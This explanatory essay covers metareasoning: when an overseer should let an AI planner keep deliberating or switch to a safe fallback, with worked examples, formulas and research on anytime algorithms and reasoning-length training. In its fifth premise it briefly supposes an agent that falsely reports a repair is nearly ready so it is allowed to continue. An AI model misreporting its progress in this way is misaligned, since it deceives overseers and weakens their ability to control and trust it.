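# When an Overseer Should Let an AI Agent Keep Deliberating or Force a Fallback

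## The choice between more thinking and a safe default

Any agent whose circumstances change while it deliberates must decide when to stop thinking and act. More thought usually yields a better plan, but the delay can make every plan worse or rule some of them out. When an AI agent works under supervision, an overseer makes part of this decision. The overseer is a program or a person that can let the agent keep deliberating, put the agent's current plan into effect, or impose a safe action that engineers fixed in advance. Researchers call the study of such decisions metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason and when to act.

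The calculations below use an invented example. A payments database is 10 minutes from running out of disk space and crashing. An AI agent is searching for a repair that keeps the service running, perhaps by deleting old log files or moving a large table to another disk. The engineers have also prepared a cruder fallback that switches the database to read-only mode, so customers can look up old payments but cannot make new ones. All values are in arbitrary units.

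| Outcome | Value | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| A repair that keeps the service running | 100 | 1 minute |
| Read-only mode | 40 | 2 minutes |
| A crash | −200 | none |

Every minute that passes before one of the two actions begins costs a further 3, because payments slow down as the disk fills.

The agent in this example is the planner, which is working out what to do. Read-only mode is the fallback, which the overseer can impose without the planner's help. The deadline, minute 10 in this example, is the time after which an action no longer achieves its purpose. Since both actions take time, a repair must begin by minute 9 and the switch to read-only mode by minute 8.

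At any moment until then, the overseer can let the planner continue, use the current plan, or impose the fallback. Only continuing leaves the decision open, and a minute later the overseer faces the same choice with 3 units gone, a little less time, and possibly a better plan.

A plan may fail, so comparing the options requires some way of handling uncertainty. The usual one is expected utility. The overseer gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an option P with possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the value

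V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose the planner's current plan has a 70 percent chance of working, and that a failed repair would crash the database. Using the plan now is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10. The fallback is worth 40, so the overseer should prefer it. The two are worth the same if the plan has an 80 percent chance of working, and above that the plan is worth more. The loss from waiting doesn't affect this comparison because both actions would start at the same moment. Letting the planner continue is harder to value because the result depends on what the planner will find and what the overseer will then do about it.

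Many planners today are language-model agents, which produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. A model that "thinks" before answering first writes intermediate text in which it works through the problem, and each token takes time. How much thinking fits before a deadline therefore depends on the machine as well as the time limit. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and sent it bursts of simultaneous requests. With 8 requests in a burst, a 45-second limit left room for roughly 1,500 tokens per answer. With 56, it left room for about 600, even though the processor was producing three times as many tokens in total.

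### Hard deadlines and rising costs of delay

In the database example, each minute of delay subtracts 3 from the value of the outcome, and the disk filling up sets a hard deadline. Without the deadline, a repair that began at minute 20 would still be worth 100 − 60 = 40, as much as the fallback at the outset. But a repair that begins at minute 9½ is only half done when the disk fills, so it is worth nothing.

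In one example from laboratory automation, delay does almost no harm until a hard deadline passes. Barazandeh and colleagues simulated an agent that judges samples of optical fibre while the production process keeps running. If the agent answers late, the system rejects the sample. In one decision, the probability that the sample was good, given the measurements, was about 0.9998. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, rejected the sample when it answered directly and accepted it when it thought first. With 2.1 seconds allowed, the acceptance arrived too late and the system threw away a good sample. With 60 seconds allowed, an acceptance arrived in time.

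In medicine, the harm from delay is more often gradual. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a computer is calculating the probability of failure to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. An unnecessary ventilator may be slow to remove and exposes her to pneumonia, but going without one she needs exposes her to cardiac arrest. Treatment is the better choice above some probability of failure, just as 80 percent is the dividing line for the repair plan. In the paper's model, delay does no harm if she doesn't need the ventilator, but if she is in respiratory failure, the benefit of treatment shrinks with every moment of delay until treating her is no better than doing nothing.

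In this set-up, the expected harm from waiting is proportional to the probability of respiratory failure, which the computer has not finished calculating. The probability of failure that justifies using the ventilator also rises as the ventilator's benefit shrinks and its risks stay the same. An overseer that computed this threshold only once, at the start, would later be using one that is too low.

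The distinction between a hard deadline and a gradual loss from delay also blurs when the time of the deadline is uncertain, because averaging over the possible times gives an expected loss that grows gradually. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that one could derive the cost of delay from the chance of a cardiac arrest at each moment, and a cardiac arrest is a hard deadline whose time nobody knows. Similarly, if traffic to the database is erratic and the overseer puts the chance of a crash in the next minute at 1 percent, waiting that minute before imposing the fallback adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 240 = 2.4 to the regular 3, because a crash is 240 units worse than the fallback.

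### Origins of the question

Horvitz and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with the first formal treatment. In 1952 he distinguished Type I rationality, inference that obeys the axioms of decision theory regardless of the effort required, from Type II rationality, which takes that effort into account. In 1968 he applied the idea to programs that search for moves in games.

In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory requires this person to compute the digit, since its value follows logically from things the person already knows. That would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that the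 attempt would end in paradox.

AI researchers took up the question again in the late 1980s with less ambitious aims. Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* separated the value of a computation's result from the loss incurred in obtaining it, and treated delay and deadlines as separate factors in that loss. The 1989 work on the ventilator called the difference between the two the expected value of computation. It also made the value of an agent's situation depend on the stakes and on the best default action, so thinking is worth less to an agent that already has a good default.

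In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) described a robot that must classify and respond to objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects appear at irregular intervals, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. Dean and Boddy separated deliberation time from reaction time, since a robot that only has to push a button can deliberate almost until the object reaches the end, while one that has to reach out and grasp it must stop earlier. They also coined the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer. They observed that when a procedure gives an answer only on completion, a robot short of time is left with some default reaction.

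By then, engineers had already built a device for that last situation, without any theory of the value of thought. In the 1970s, Roy Campbell's group at the University of Illinois developed it under a NASA grant and called it the deadline mechanism. *A Project To Investigate Mechanisms and Methodologies for the Design and Construction* (Campbell, 1979) describes the mechanism and a thesis on it by K. H. Horton. For each task with a time limit, the programmer writes two routines. The primary gives better service but may run too long. The alternate is simpler and produces an acceptable result in a known, fixed time. In a computer network, for instance, the primary might look for the best route given current traffic, while the alternate takes any open route. A supervisor tracks the time and switches to the alternate if the primary has not finished. The idea grew out of recovery blocks, an earlier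 technique in which a program checks a routine's result and, if the check fails, restores the previous state and tries another routine. Horton saw that restoring the state does not help when a routine misses its deadline, because it does not recover the lost time.

Horton tested the mechanism in simulations of ten services sharing one processor. Without it, the system missed about 2 percent of its deadlines at a tenth of the maximum load, even in the mildest case, where primaries took no longer on average than alternates. It missed many more when primaries ran longer. With the mechanism, the system missed no deadlines but completed fewer primaries.

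The deadline mechanism and the decision-theoretic work lead to different choices for the database. In the variant of the mechanism that runs the alternate last, the supervisor would let the planner search until minute 8 and then switch to read-only mode, which by then is worth 40 − 24 = 16. Switching immediately is worth 40. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the planner's chance of finding a working repair in that time, which the mechanism does not estimate. The mechanism guarantees that something acceptable happens before the deadline. Horvitz's approach is also meant to identify when waiting for the deadline is a mistake.

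### The argument for stopping, and its premises

At each moment, the overseer should take the option with the highest expected value. Letting the planner continue is better than stopping it only if some further period of thinking is expected to improve the eventual outcome enough to outweigh the delay. Otherwise, the overseer should stop the planner and use either the current plan or the fallback, whichever has the higher expected value.

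Applying this conclusion to a real planner requires five premises, each of which can be false, even though the conclusion sounds almost like a truism when stated this way.

1. The stakes can be valued. The overseer needs numbers for success, for the fallback, for failure and for delay, and its choices move with them. If a crash were worth −500 instead of −200, the current plan would need a 90 percent chance of working to beat the fallback. If read-only mode were worth 10 instead of 40, 70 percent would do. Some operators may refuse to accept any risk of a crash for any gain at all. No finite number represents that attitude, because expected utility theory assumes that no outcome is infinitely worse than another.

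2. The planner's progress can be predicted. The overseer has to estimate what another minute of thinking will bring before that minute has passed. Horvitz and colleagues did not ask for perfect forecasts; they worked with partial knowledge of how a procedure performs, which a system can refine with experience. But their procedures tightened an estimate of a probability step by step. An agent hunting for a repair may have nothing to show for seven minutes and the whole answer in the eighth.

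3. The fallback stays available and is acceptable. The calculation assumes that read-only mode can be had at any time up to minute 8. That would be wrong if the switch itself needed free disk space, or if the planner, in the course of its search, had changed a setting that the switch relies on. Acceptability is a separate matter. Refusing all new payments for an hour may be tolerable on a quiet night and ruinous on the day a client pays its staff.

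4. Deciding is cheap. Dean and Boddy left the time needed to schedule deliberation out of their accounts, and argued that it is negligible when the robot has only a few events to think about. A program that compares three numbers meets this condition easily. A person who needs three minutes to read the planner's proposal has spent 9 units and almost a third of the time available. Savage's worry also returns here, since an overseer whose own deliberation is expensive would first have to decide whether that deliberation is worth having.

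5. The planner does not change its behaviour in response to the rule. The argument treats the planner as a process that runs the same way whatever the overseer's policy is. That is a fair description of a routine that classifies objects on a conveyor belt. A language-model agent can take the policy into account: in their deadline experiments Barazandeh and colleagues stated the cutoff in the model's instructions. An agent that shortens its search to fit the time may be doing exactly what its operators want. The trouble comes if training has rewarded agents for being allowed to continue. Such an agent could learn to report that a repair is nearly ready when it is not, and forecasts that the overseer built from earlier, more candid runs would then keep it waiting too long.

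## What further thinking is worth

To apply the argument for stopping, an overseer needs a number for thinking that has not happened yet. Horvitz and colleagues defined one in 1989. They described an agent's situation by the quality of its current result, v, and the resources it has already spent, r, such as time and memory. A function U gives the overall value of any combination of the two. If the agent goes on thinking until it has spent r′, it may end up with any of several results v′. The expected value of computation is the average value of those possible situations, weighted by their probabilities, minus the value of the present one:

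EVC(r′) = Σ p(v′ | r′) U(v′, r′) − U(v, r)

Often one can score the result separately from the cost of obtaining it. If Q is the value of the result, C is the cost of the resources, and the overall value is simply Q − C, the formula splits in two:

EVC(r′) = [Σ p(v′ | r′) Q(v′) − Q(v)] − [C(r′) − C(r)]

The value of further thinking is the expected improvement in the result minus the added drawbacks, mainly delay. The agent should stop once no amount of further thinking has a positive value.

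Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald arrived at much the same formula in 1991 by treating a computation as an action like any other. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, set out their account. At every moment the agent has a default action a, the best it has found so far. A computation may lead it to choose a different action a′. The net value of the computation is

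V = [U(a′) − U(a)] − T,

where T is the loss from acting later. The agent runs whichever computation has the highest expected net value until none is positive, and then carries out the default. Suppose a chief executive is about to make an unpopular cut and could first run a simulation that takes a week. The simulation is worth the value of acting on its findings next week, minus the value of making the cut today.

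A computation that ends without a decision is harder to value, because its worth depends on the thinking that follows. *Learning to select computations* (2017) handles this by treating deliberation as a sequential decision problem, with the agent's beliefs as states and its computations as moves. Russell and Wefald considered a full calculation infeasible and used the one-step rule instead.

### Thinking pays only if it may change the action

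If a′ is certain to be the same as a, the two utilities in Russell and Wefald's formula cancel and only the cost term remains. A computation that cannot change the choice therefore has negative net value, even if it improves the planner's understanding of the problem. When an overseer's best available action is the fallback, the value of further thinking has to be measured against the fallback. In the database example, a minute of thought that raised the repair plan's chance of working from 70 to 79 percent would be worth nothing if the search ended there, because read-only mode is the better choice below 80 percent.

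Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a general result that applies to fallbacks. Suppose an agent has some uncertain options and one option whose value is known exactly. The known values at which further thinking is worthwhile form a single unbroken range, which, unless it is empty, includes the estimated value of the best uncertain option. With one plan and one fallback, the overseer should impose a much better fallback at once, ignore a much worse one, and let the agent deliberate when the fallback's value is in between.

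A small example shows the most that thinking could be worth. An agent can accept or reject a sample. Accepting earns 1 if the sample is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while rejecting earns 0. If perfect thinking instantly revealed whether the sample is good, the agent would accept only good samples, so its expected earnings would equal the chance that the sample is good.

| Chance that the sample is good | Best action now | Value of that action | Value with perfect thinking | Gain from thinking |
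|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Reject | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Accept | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | Accept | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The gain from perfect information is largest when the agent cannot tell which action is better and almost disappears when it is nearly sure. Hay and colleagues showed that, under the best possible policy, the average number of thinking steps is at most this gain divided by the penalty for each step. If the penalty is 0.02, the limit is 15 steps when the agent's preferred action has a 0.7 chance of being better. At 0.99, the limit is half a step, which in practice means acting immediately.

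The limit applies only to average spending. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an action that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the second action at a small cost per trial. Whenever its simulated successes and failures are level, the two rates are again equally likely, so another trial is worth as much as the first one was. Chance can keep bringing the counts back to level long after the agent has spent more than the decision was worth. An ideal agent would sometimes keep simulating even then, because the money already spent is gone either way.

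These calculations all use the decision-maker's probabilities before thinking, which may be far from what the evidence supports. In the optical-fibre experiment described earlier, the model answered directly and rejected a sample that was almost certainly good. With the payoffs in the table, reversing that decision by thinking was worth almost 1. An overseer that trusted the model's first impression would have estimated a much lower value.

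### The ventilator decision, step by step

The patient with breathing difficulty, introduced above, is the fullest early example of the calculation. Let b be the benefit of a ventilator she needs and h the harm of one she doesn't. At a probability p of respiratory failure, treatment gains pb and loses (1 − p)h on average. The two are equal at the threshold

p* = h / (h + b).

Horvitz and colleagues did not assign values to the utilities, so the numbers here are invented. If h is 20 and b is 80, the doctors should treat when the probability is above 20 percent. If delay reduces the benefit to 40, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and if it reduces the benefit to 20, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

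Horvitz and colleagues write φ for the probability of failure that the computer would compute if it had time to finish. Before then, it has only upper and lower bounds on φ. The researchers assume that every value between the bounds is equally likely, so anyone who must act immediately should use the average. With bounds of 0 and 0.6, the average is 0.3, which is above the threshold, so the doctors should treat. Treatment is worth 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 10 more than no treatment.

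The value of perfect computation is the value of learning φ immediately. A third of the time, φ would be below 0.2 and the doctors would withhold the ventilator. Using it in those cases would have lost 10 on average, so learning φ is worth a third of 10, or about 3.3. If the bounds on φ had been 0.25 and 0.6, learning it would be worth nothing, because the doctors would use the ventilator whatever the value of φ.

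Even a finished calculation gives only a probability that the patient was in respiratory failure. Knowing for certain would be worth 14, because the doctors could then gain 0.3 × 80 = 24 instead of 10, but more computing on the same evidence can't provide that certainty. An overseer that values the planner's further thinking as if it would produce certainty can therefore greatly overestimate its value.

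Real computation also takes time. To find its value after a delay t, we average over the estimates the computer might have reached by then, assuming the best decision for each estimate and a smaller benefit from treatment than now. We cannot simply subtract the harm from delay at the end, as the split formula does, because delay harms the patient only if she needs the ventilator. Suppose the benefit of treatment falls from 80 to 70 by the time the calculation finishes. The value of finishing then drops from 3.3 to 0.7. If the benefit falls to 65, the value is about −0.6, and the doctors should treat immediately using the rough estimate.

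Horvitz and colleagues tested the approach on a network of 37 linked medical variables. Their program broke the calculation into subproblems, solved the most informative ones first, and narrowed the bounds on the answer after each. On a 17-megahertz processor, a subproblem took 12 seconds, and in a typical run the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. One way of dividing up the network produced 144 subproblems, which would take almost half an hour at that speed. In sample cases, the program could determine well before the end which side of the treatment threshold the answer was on, and most of the value of perfect computation came early. Horvitz and colleagues called these results preliminary. Each update used a single piece of evidence, and they did not measure how often the method would lead to a better treatment. The method also benefits from bounds guaranteed to contain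 the answer, which a language model's half-finished reasoning does not provide.

### Delay, money and catastrophe on one scale

The formulas work only if delay and results are measured in the same units. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, contrasts its own model, which penalizes thinking and acting in one "currency", with planners that have a time limit but no rate for converting time into reward. A time limit is easier to set, but an overseer that has only a limit cannot tell whether stopping earlier would be better. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) offers a more flexible scheme, in which utility depends jointly on the outcome and the resources the computation used, so an answer that comes a second late can be worth nothing. Someone still has to assign a value to each combination of outcome and resource use.

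A possible catastrophe makes this harder, though less so when the fallback is safe. If accepting a bad sample in the earlier example loses 1,000, the agent should accept only when the probability that the sample is good is above 99.9 percent, so at 99 percent it should reject. Perfect thinking would let it accept the good samples, for a gain of 0.99. Raising the loss to a million leaves the gain at 0.99, because the agent can already avoid the catastrophe by rejecting. But a large loss does raise the precision the agent needs before it accepts. With a loss of 1,000, it has to distinguish a 99.8 percent chance from a 99.95 percent chance, and few planners can estimate their own reliability that finely.

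If the catastrophe can also happen while the planner is thinking, or after the fallback has begun, both the benefit of more thinking and the harm from delay grow with the size of the loss, so the overseer can compare probabilities directly. If another minute of thinking is expected to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, but the delay adds 0.2 points, the planner should continue whether the loss is a thousand or a million. This shortcut works only when the catastrophe outweighs everything else at stake, and it is very sensitive to errors in the two small probabilities. Hay and colleagues' limit on deliberation doesn't help here, even though they assume that utilities are bounded. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as the delay from one step, their limit may allow hundreds of thousands of steps.

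### Deciding how long to decide

An overseer also uses time when it works out how long the planner should think. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) presents this as an objection to the whole approach. An agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for computation has a new function to maximise, and maximising it takes further computation that the agent should also account for, and so on without end. The higher-level problem is also typically harder than the original one. In everyday life people stop at some point, and Han-Ti Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* describes the philosophical task as explaining why it is rational to stop there.

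The regress need not make the theory inconsistent. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, continued it through infinitely many levels and obtained a model of everything the agent believes it could do, including every way of refining its own views. In that model, the agent picks the option it perceives as best. This is reassuring for economists who want to model limited rationality, but it doesn't give engineers a procedure to run. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) takes a more practical approach to what it calls "Hamlet's problem" and accepts that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal.

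How much that concession costs depends on how quickly the top level works. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, included the time spent on their own optimisation as a fixed term. In one of their models, the result after t seconds of thinking is worth 1 − e^(−kt), so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and each second costs c. Thinking should stop when the next second's improvement is worth just what the second costs, which happens at

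t* = ln(k/c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the ideal deliberation time, t*, is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If the penalty for delay, c, doubles to 0.08, t* drops to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese assumed that finding t* takes a hundredth of a second, which hardly affects the result. In their model, an overseer could spend up to 5.8 seconds finding t* at the lower penalty, but only 0.27 seconds at the higher one, before it would be better to act without deliberating. A person could perhaps supervise at the lower penalty, but would be too slow at the higher one.

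Horvitz and Breese also considered metareasoning that speeds up the work itself, for example by finding an easier formulation of the problem. The total time is then

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm,

where t_e is the time spent solving the problem, t_m the time spent preparing to solve it, and t_mm the fixed time spent dividing up the other two. If the solver is already fast, preparation deserves no time. If preparation is what makes it fast, the share can be large. In one version of the model, where speed starts at zero, grows in proportion to preparation and matters as much as solving time, the ideal is an even split. So it would be wrong to assume that metareasoning should always take up a tiny part of the time available.

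The designers can also do much of this thinking in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* develops the idea of bounded optimality, which means finding the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, instead of the best action at each moment. The designers can spend weeks comparing stopping rules before the system goes into service, so that the overseer only looks up the answer at run time. The regress then no longer matters under the deadline, although the designers still have to decide when their own analysis is good enough, and the quality of the rule depends on how well they forecast the situations in which it will be used.

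Lin and colleagues studied in 2015 how hard this problem is in general. In their model, an agent must reach a goal through actions with uncertain results. At each step it either follows its current plan or spends the step running a planning program that may improve the plan. They proved that finding the best policy takes at most polynomially more time than running the planning program to completion. They also proved that the problem is P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and suggests that parallel processors would not help much.

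Optimal metareasoning is only polynomially harder than solving the original problem, but the paper concludes that it is still impractical. It takes appreciably more computation than the original problem, so the agent must also decide how to divide its time between the two, which is another metareasoning problem. The paper's construction may require running the planner to the end to find out when it should have stopped, and it assumes that every step the planner will take is known beforehand. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* derives further hardness results, including one for an agent that has to spread its deliberation over several candidate actions.

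Approximations can still do well. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* describes an Othello program that chose its search steps by their estimated value. It soundly beat a standard search that scored positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) tested a system on several medical networks and found that it can be worth using some of the valuable time available to decide how to solve the problem.

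Lin and colleagues' own approximation predicted the next improvement in the plan from the last one. It outperformed simple policies, such as planning for a fixed time at the start, in simulated grid worlds where careful planning could cut the cost of reaching the goal about tenfold. It did badly in a world where wind carried the agent away from the goal whenever it paused to think. The agent sometimes drifted into an unfamiliar place where it had no record of past improvements, so it stopped to think again and drifted further. In that world, thinking for one to three steps at the start and then acting was nearly optimal. An overseer of a real system could fall into the same loop if conditions keep changing faster than it can gather evidence about the planner's progress.

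### Training language models to weigh the cost of thinking

With language models, developers can try to build the trade-off into the planner through training. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt, using the reward

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · length(z).

Here x is a question, y is its correct answer, z is the model's written reasoning, and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The reward is how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty γ for each token. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each training question. The researchers kept those that scored above average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times.

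The baseline was STaR, an earlier method that trains on reasoning that led to correct answers, regardless of length. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, average reasoning length fell from STaR's 215 tokens to 146, and accuracy was 63.5 percent, compared with 61.9 for STaR. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones after training, while the standard chat version of the same model wrote about 220 on both. On a separate test outside the training subjects, the larger model scored 36.4 percent and STaR scored 40.2, although the margins of error overlap.

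This reward differs from the value of computation in ways that matter to an overseer. It depends on how much the reasoning changes the log-probability of the correct answer, whether or not the model's answer changes. Reasoning that raises the chance of the correct answer from 1 to 10 percent adds 2.3 to the reward before the token penalty, even though the model will probably still be wrong. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds only 0.1. The penalty also rises by the same amount with each token, so an answer that comes one token after a deadline scores almost the same as one that comes on time. The formula also needs the correct answer, which is available only in training. After training, the model tends to stop at certain points, but it doesn't produce a figure that an overseer could read. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test agents, and they note that a reward for agents would also need a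 penalty for tool use.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) treats the work as evidence that the theory can be applied in modern models, but points out that the work tunes existing reasoning without adding new ways to self-monitor. Much of the later work keeps the penalty for thinking and simplifies the rest. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reward for a correct answer shrinks as it uses more words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to mark second thoughts. The developers exempted the model's thinking mode on mathematics and reasoning tasks, where second thoughts may be useful. *When to Rethink* (2026) penalizes a model that interprets images for each extra round of checking. Higher penalties reduced the number of rounds with little effect on accuracy, until the highest penalty tested made the model stop too early on some questions. In *StartLux-Decision*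 (2026), the penalty begins only after a set number of tokens. Setting that number low made the models better calibrated and more likely to finish, but less accurate on decisions that needed long calculations.

Two other projects make the choice between continuing and stopping explicit. The model in *SLPO* (2026) reasons in internal states instead of words, and an added component gives the probability of stopping at each state. In the first stage of training, the developers halt the reasoning at every candidate length and check whether the answer is correct. A late correct stop counts as much as an early one, so the component learns when thinking has succeeded but not whether it was worth the time. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) makes the decision while the model is running. After two promising steps in a row, the system prompts the model for a tentative answer and uses the model's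 confidence in it to decide whether to stop. If that confidence is justified, this roughly tests whether more thought could change the action.

Whoever sets the charge needs to know how much additional tokens help. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), switching on a small model's thinking mode raised accuracy from 53.0 to 77.1 percent and used 6,785 more tokens, or about 281 per percentage point. The paper calls this a marginal cost, but it is an average over the whole run. A decision to stop depends on the next few hundred tokens, which can help much more or much less than the average. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured a gain of 3.2 percent per 500 tokens early in one model's reasoning and a loss beyond 12,000 tokens.

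According to *Exstill* (2026), commercial providers let customers choose how much a model thinks through an effort setting, and raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. An operator can choose a lower setting when time is short, but the right setting also depends on how busy the machine is. If every second of delay does the same harm, each token in Barazandeh and colleagues' tests did about two and a half times as much harm under the heavy load as under the light one.

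## How answers improve with time, and what happens when thinking is cut short

An effort setting, chosen before a model starts, roughly determines how much it will think. An overseer with a deadline also has to judge, while the planner is running, what it would get by stopping the planner now and how much better the answer would be a minute later. Both judgements are easiest if the planner is what Dean and Boddy called an anytime algorithm, which always has a usable answer ready.

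Calculating the number e, about 2.71828, is a simple example. A program can add 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120 and so on, and the running total goes from 2 to 2.5, 2.667, 2.708 and 2.717. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, counts such series approximations as anytime algorithms. This one has the properties an overseer would want. The program can calculate a limit on the remaining error, so the quality of the answer is measurable. The total gets closer to e with each term, and after the first two terms each addition is smaller than the last, so returns diminish.

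Zilberstein distinguishes three kinds of quality in an answer: certainty, accuracy and specificity. Certainty is the chance that the answer is right, like the 70 percent chance that the repair plan for the database works. Accuracy is the distance from the exact answer, which suits an estimate of when the disk will fill up. Specificity is the level of detail. A planner may soon conclude that it should move a large table but need several more minutes to settle the exact commands, and until then the overseer can't carry out the plan, even though it is correct.

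Steady improvement often depends on being able to measure an answer's quality. A program that searches for a short route can quickly compare each new route with the best so far and keep the shorter, so its answer never gets worse, even if the search starts finding longer routes. Diminishing returns make forecasting easier, because if the next minute of thinking would not help enough to justify the delay, no later minute will either, as long as delay does not become less harmful. But Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) warn in *Stop! Planner Time* that real planners rarely improve so smoothly.

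Grass and Zilberstein (1995), in *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools*, add the practical requirement that the procedure should be able to resume from where it stopped after an interruption. The overseer can then inspect the current answer without having to use it.

### Planners that need to know their time in advance

Some procedures must know at the start how long they have. Zilberstein mentions an automated repair system that makes a diagnosis and then works out a treatment. Suppose that t minutes of work bring the diagnosis to a quality of 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and the treatment to 1 − e^(−λ₂t), and that the quality of the result is the sum of the two. With T minutes in total, the best time to spend on the diagnosis is

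x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂T) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5, a system with 8 minutes should spend 3.1 on the diagnosis and 4.9 on the treatment. With 2 minutes, it should spend 1.1 on the diagnosis and 0.9 on the treatment. A system that expected 8 minutes but must stop after 3 is still working on the diagnosis and has no treatment to recommend.

Zilberstein calls such a procedure a contract algorithm. It makes good use of the time allotted in advance but may return nothing useful if stopped early. An interruptible algorithm has a usable answer throughout its run. Contract algorithms are usually easier to build, especially from several parts, so a general way to make them interruptible would help.

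Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, found a way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs the algorithm with a short time limit, then starts it again with twice as much time, and keeps doubling. When interrupted, it returns the result of the last run that finished.

| Length of run | Run finishes at | Longest finished run just before that | Time elapsed ÷ longest finished run |
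|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | minute 1 | none | – |
| 2 minutes | minute 3 | 1 minute | 3 |
| 4 minutes | minute 7 | 2 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 minutes | minute 15 | 4 minutes | 3.75 |

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. If that run takes 2^i minutes, almost 2^(i+1) − 1 minutes have passed, and the longest finished run took 2^(i−1) minutes. Dividing the elapsed time by the length of the longest finished run gives at most 4 − 1/2^(i−1), which is always below 4. So once the first run is over, the system always has an answer at least as good as one from a single run lasting a quarter of the elapsed time.

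Doubling the length of each run is the best rate of growth. If each run is a times as long as the previous one, the factor approaches a²/(a − 1), a formula used in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020). This equals 4 when a is 2, 4.5 when a is 1.5 or 3, and 12.1 when a is 1.1. When growth is too slow, the system wastes time on many runs of nearly the same length. When it is too fast, the interruption is likely to come in the middle of one very long run.

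*Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) notes that less regular schedules cannot beat a factor of 4 either. Suppose one guaranteed a smaller factor, r. Let g be the total time elapsed at the end of one run divided by the total at the end of the previous run. To keep the guarantee, the next such ratio can be at most r(1 − 1/g), which is smaller than g by at least 2√r − r. That amount is positive when r is below 4, so the ratio must fall by at least that much with every run. It would eventually drop below 1, which is impossible because the total time elapsed cannot decrease.

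An overseer often knows roughly when it will need an answer. Angelopoulos and Kamali give the example of a medical system that doctors will probably consult just before a scheduled operation. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that, under mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve the factor of 4, so a designer who wants to keep that guarantee can adjust only the length of the first run. Angelopoulos and Kamali choose that length so that a run finishes exactly at the predicted time. For a prediction of 7 minutes 45 seconds, runs of 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 1 minute, 2 minutes and 4 minutes would fit. The last run takes up about half the time, so the factor drops to about 2.

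But if the interruption comes a moment too soon, only the two-minute result is ready. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, prove that for every schedule with the ideal factors of 2 and 4, an arbitrarily small error in the prediction can raise the factor from 2 to almost 4. One remedy is to finish the last run early as a safety margin. If it finishes 10 percent before the predicted time, the system can tolerate an interruption up to 10 percent early, but the factor is 2.2 when the prediction is right. Another remedy is to predict a probability distribution over interruption times. The best schedule then has a factor of about 2.77 or less, measured on averages.

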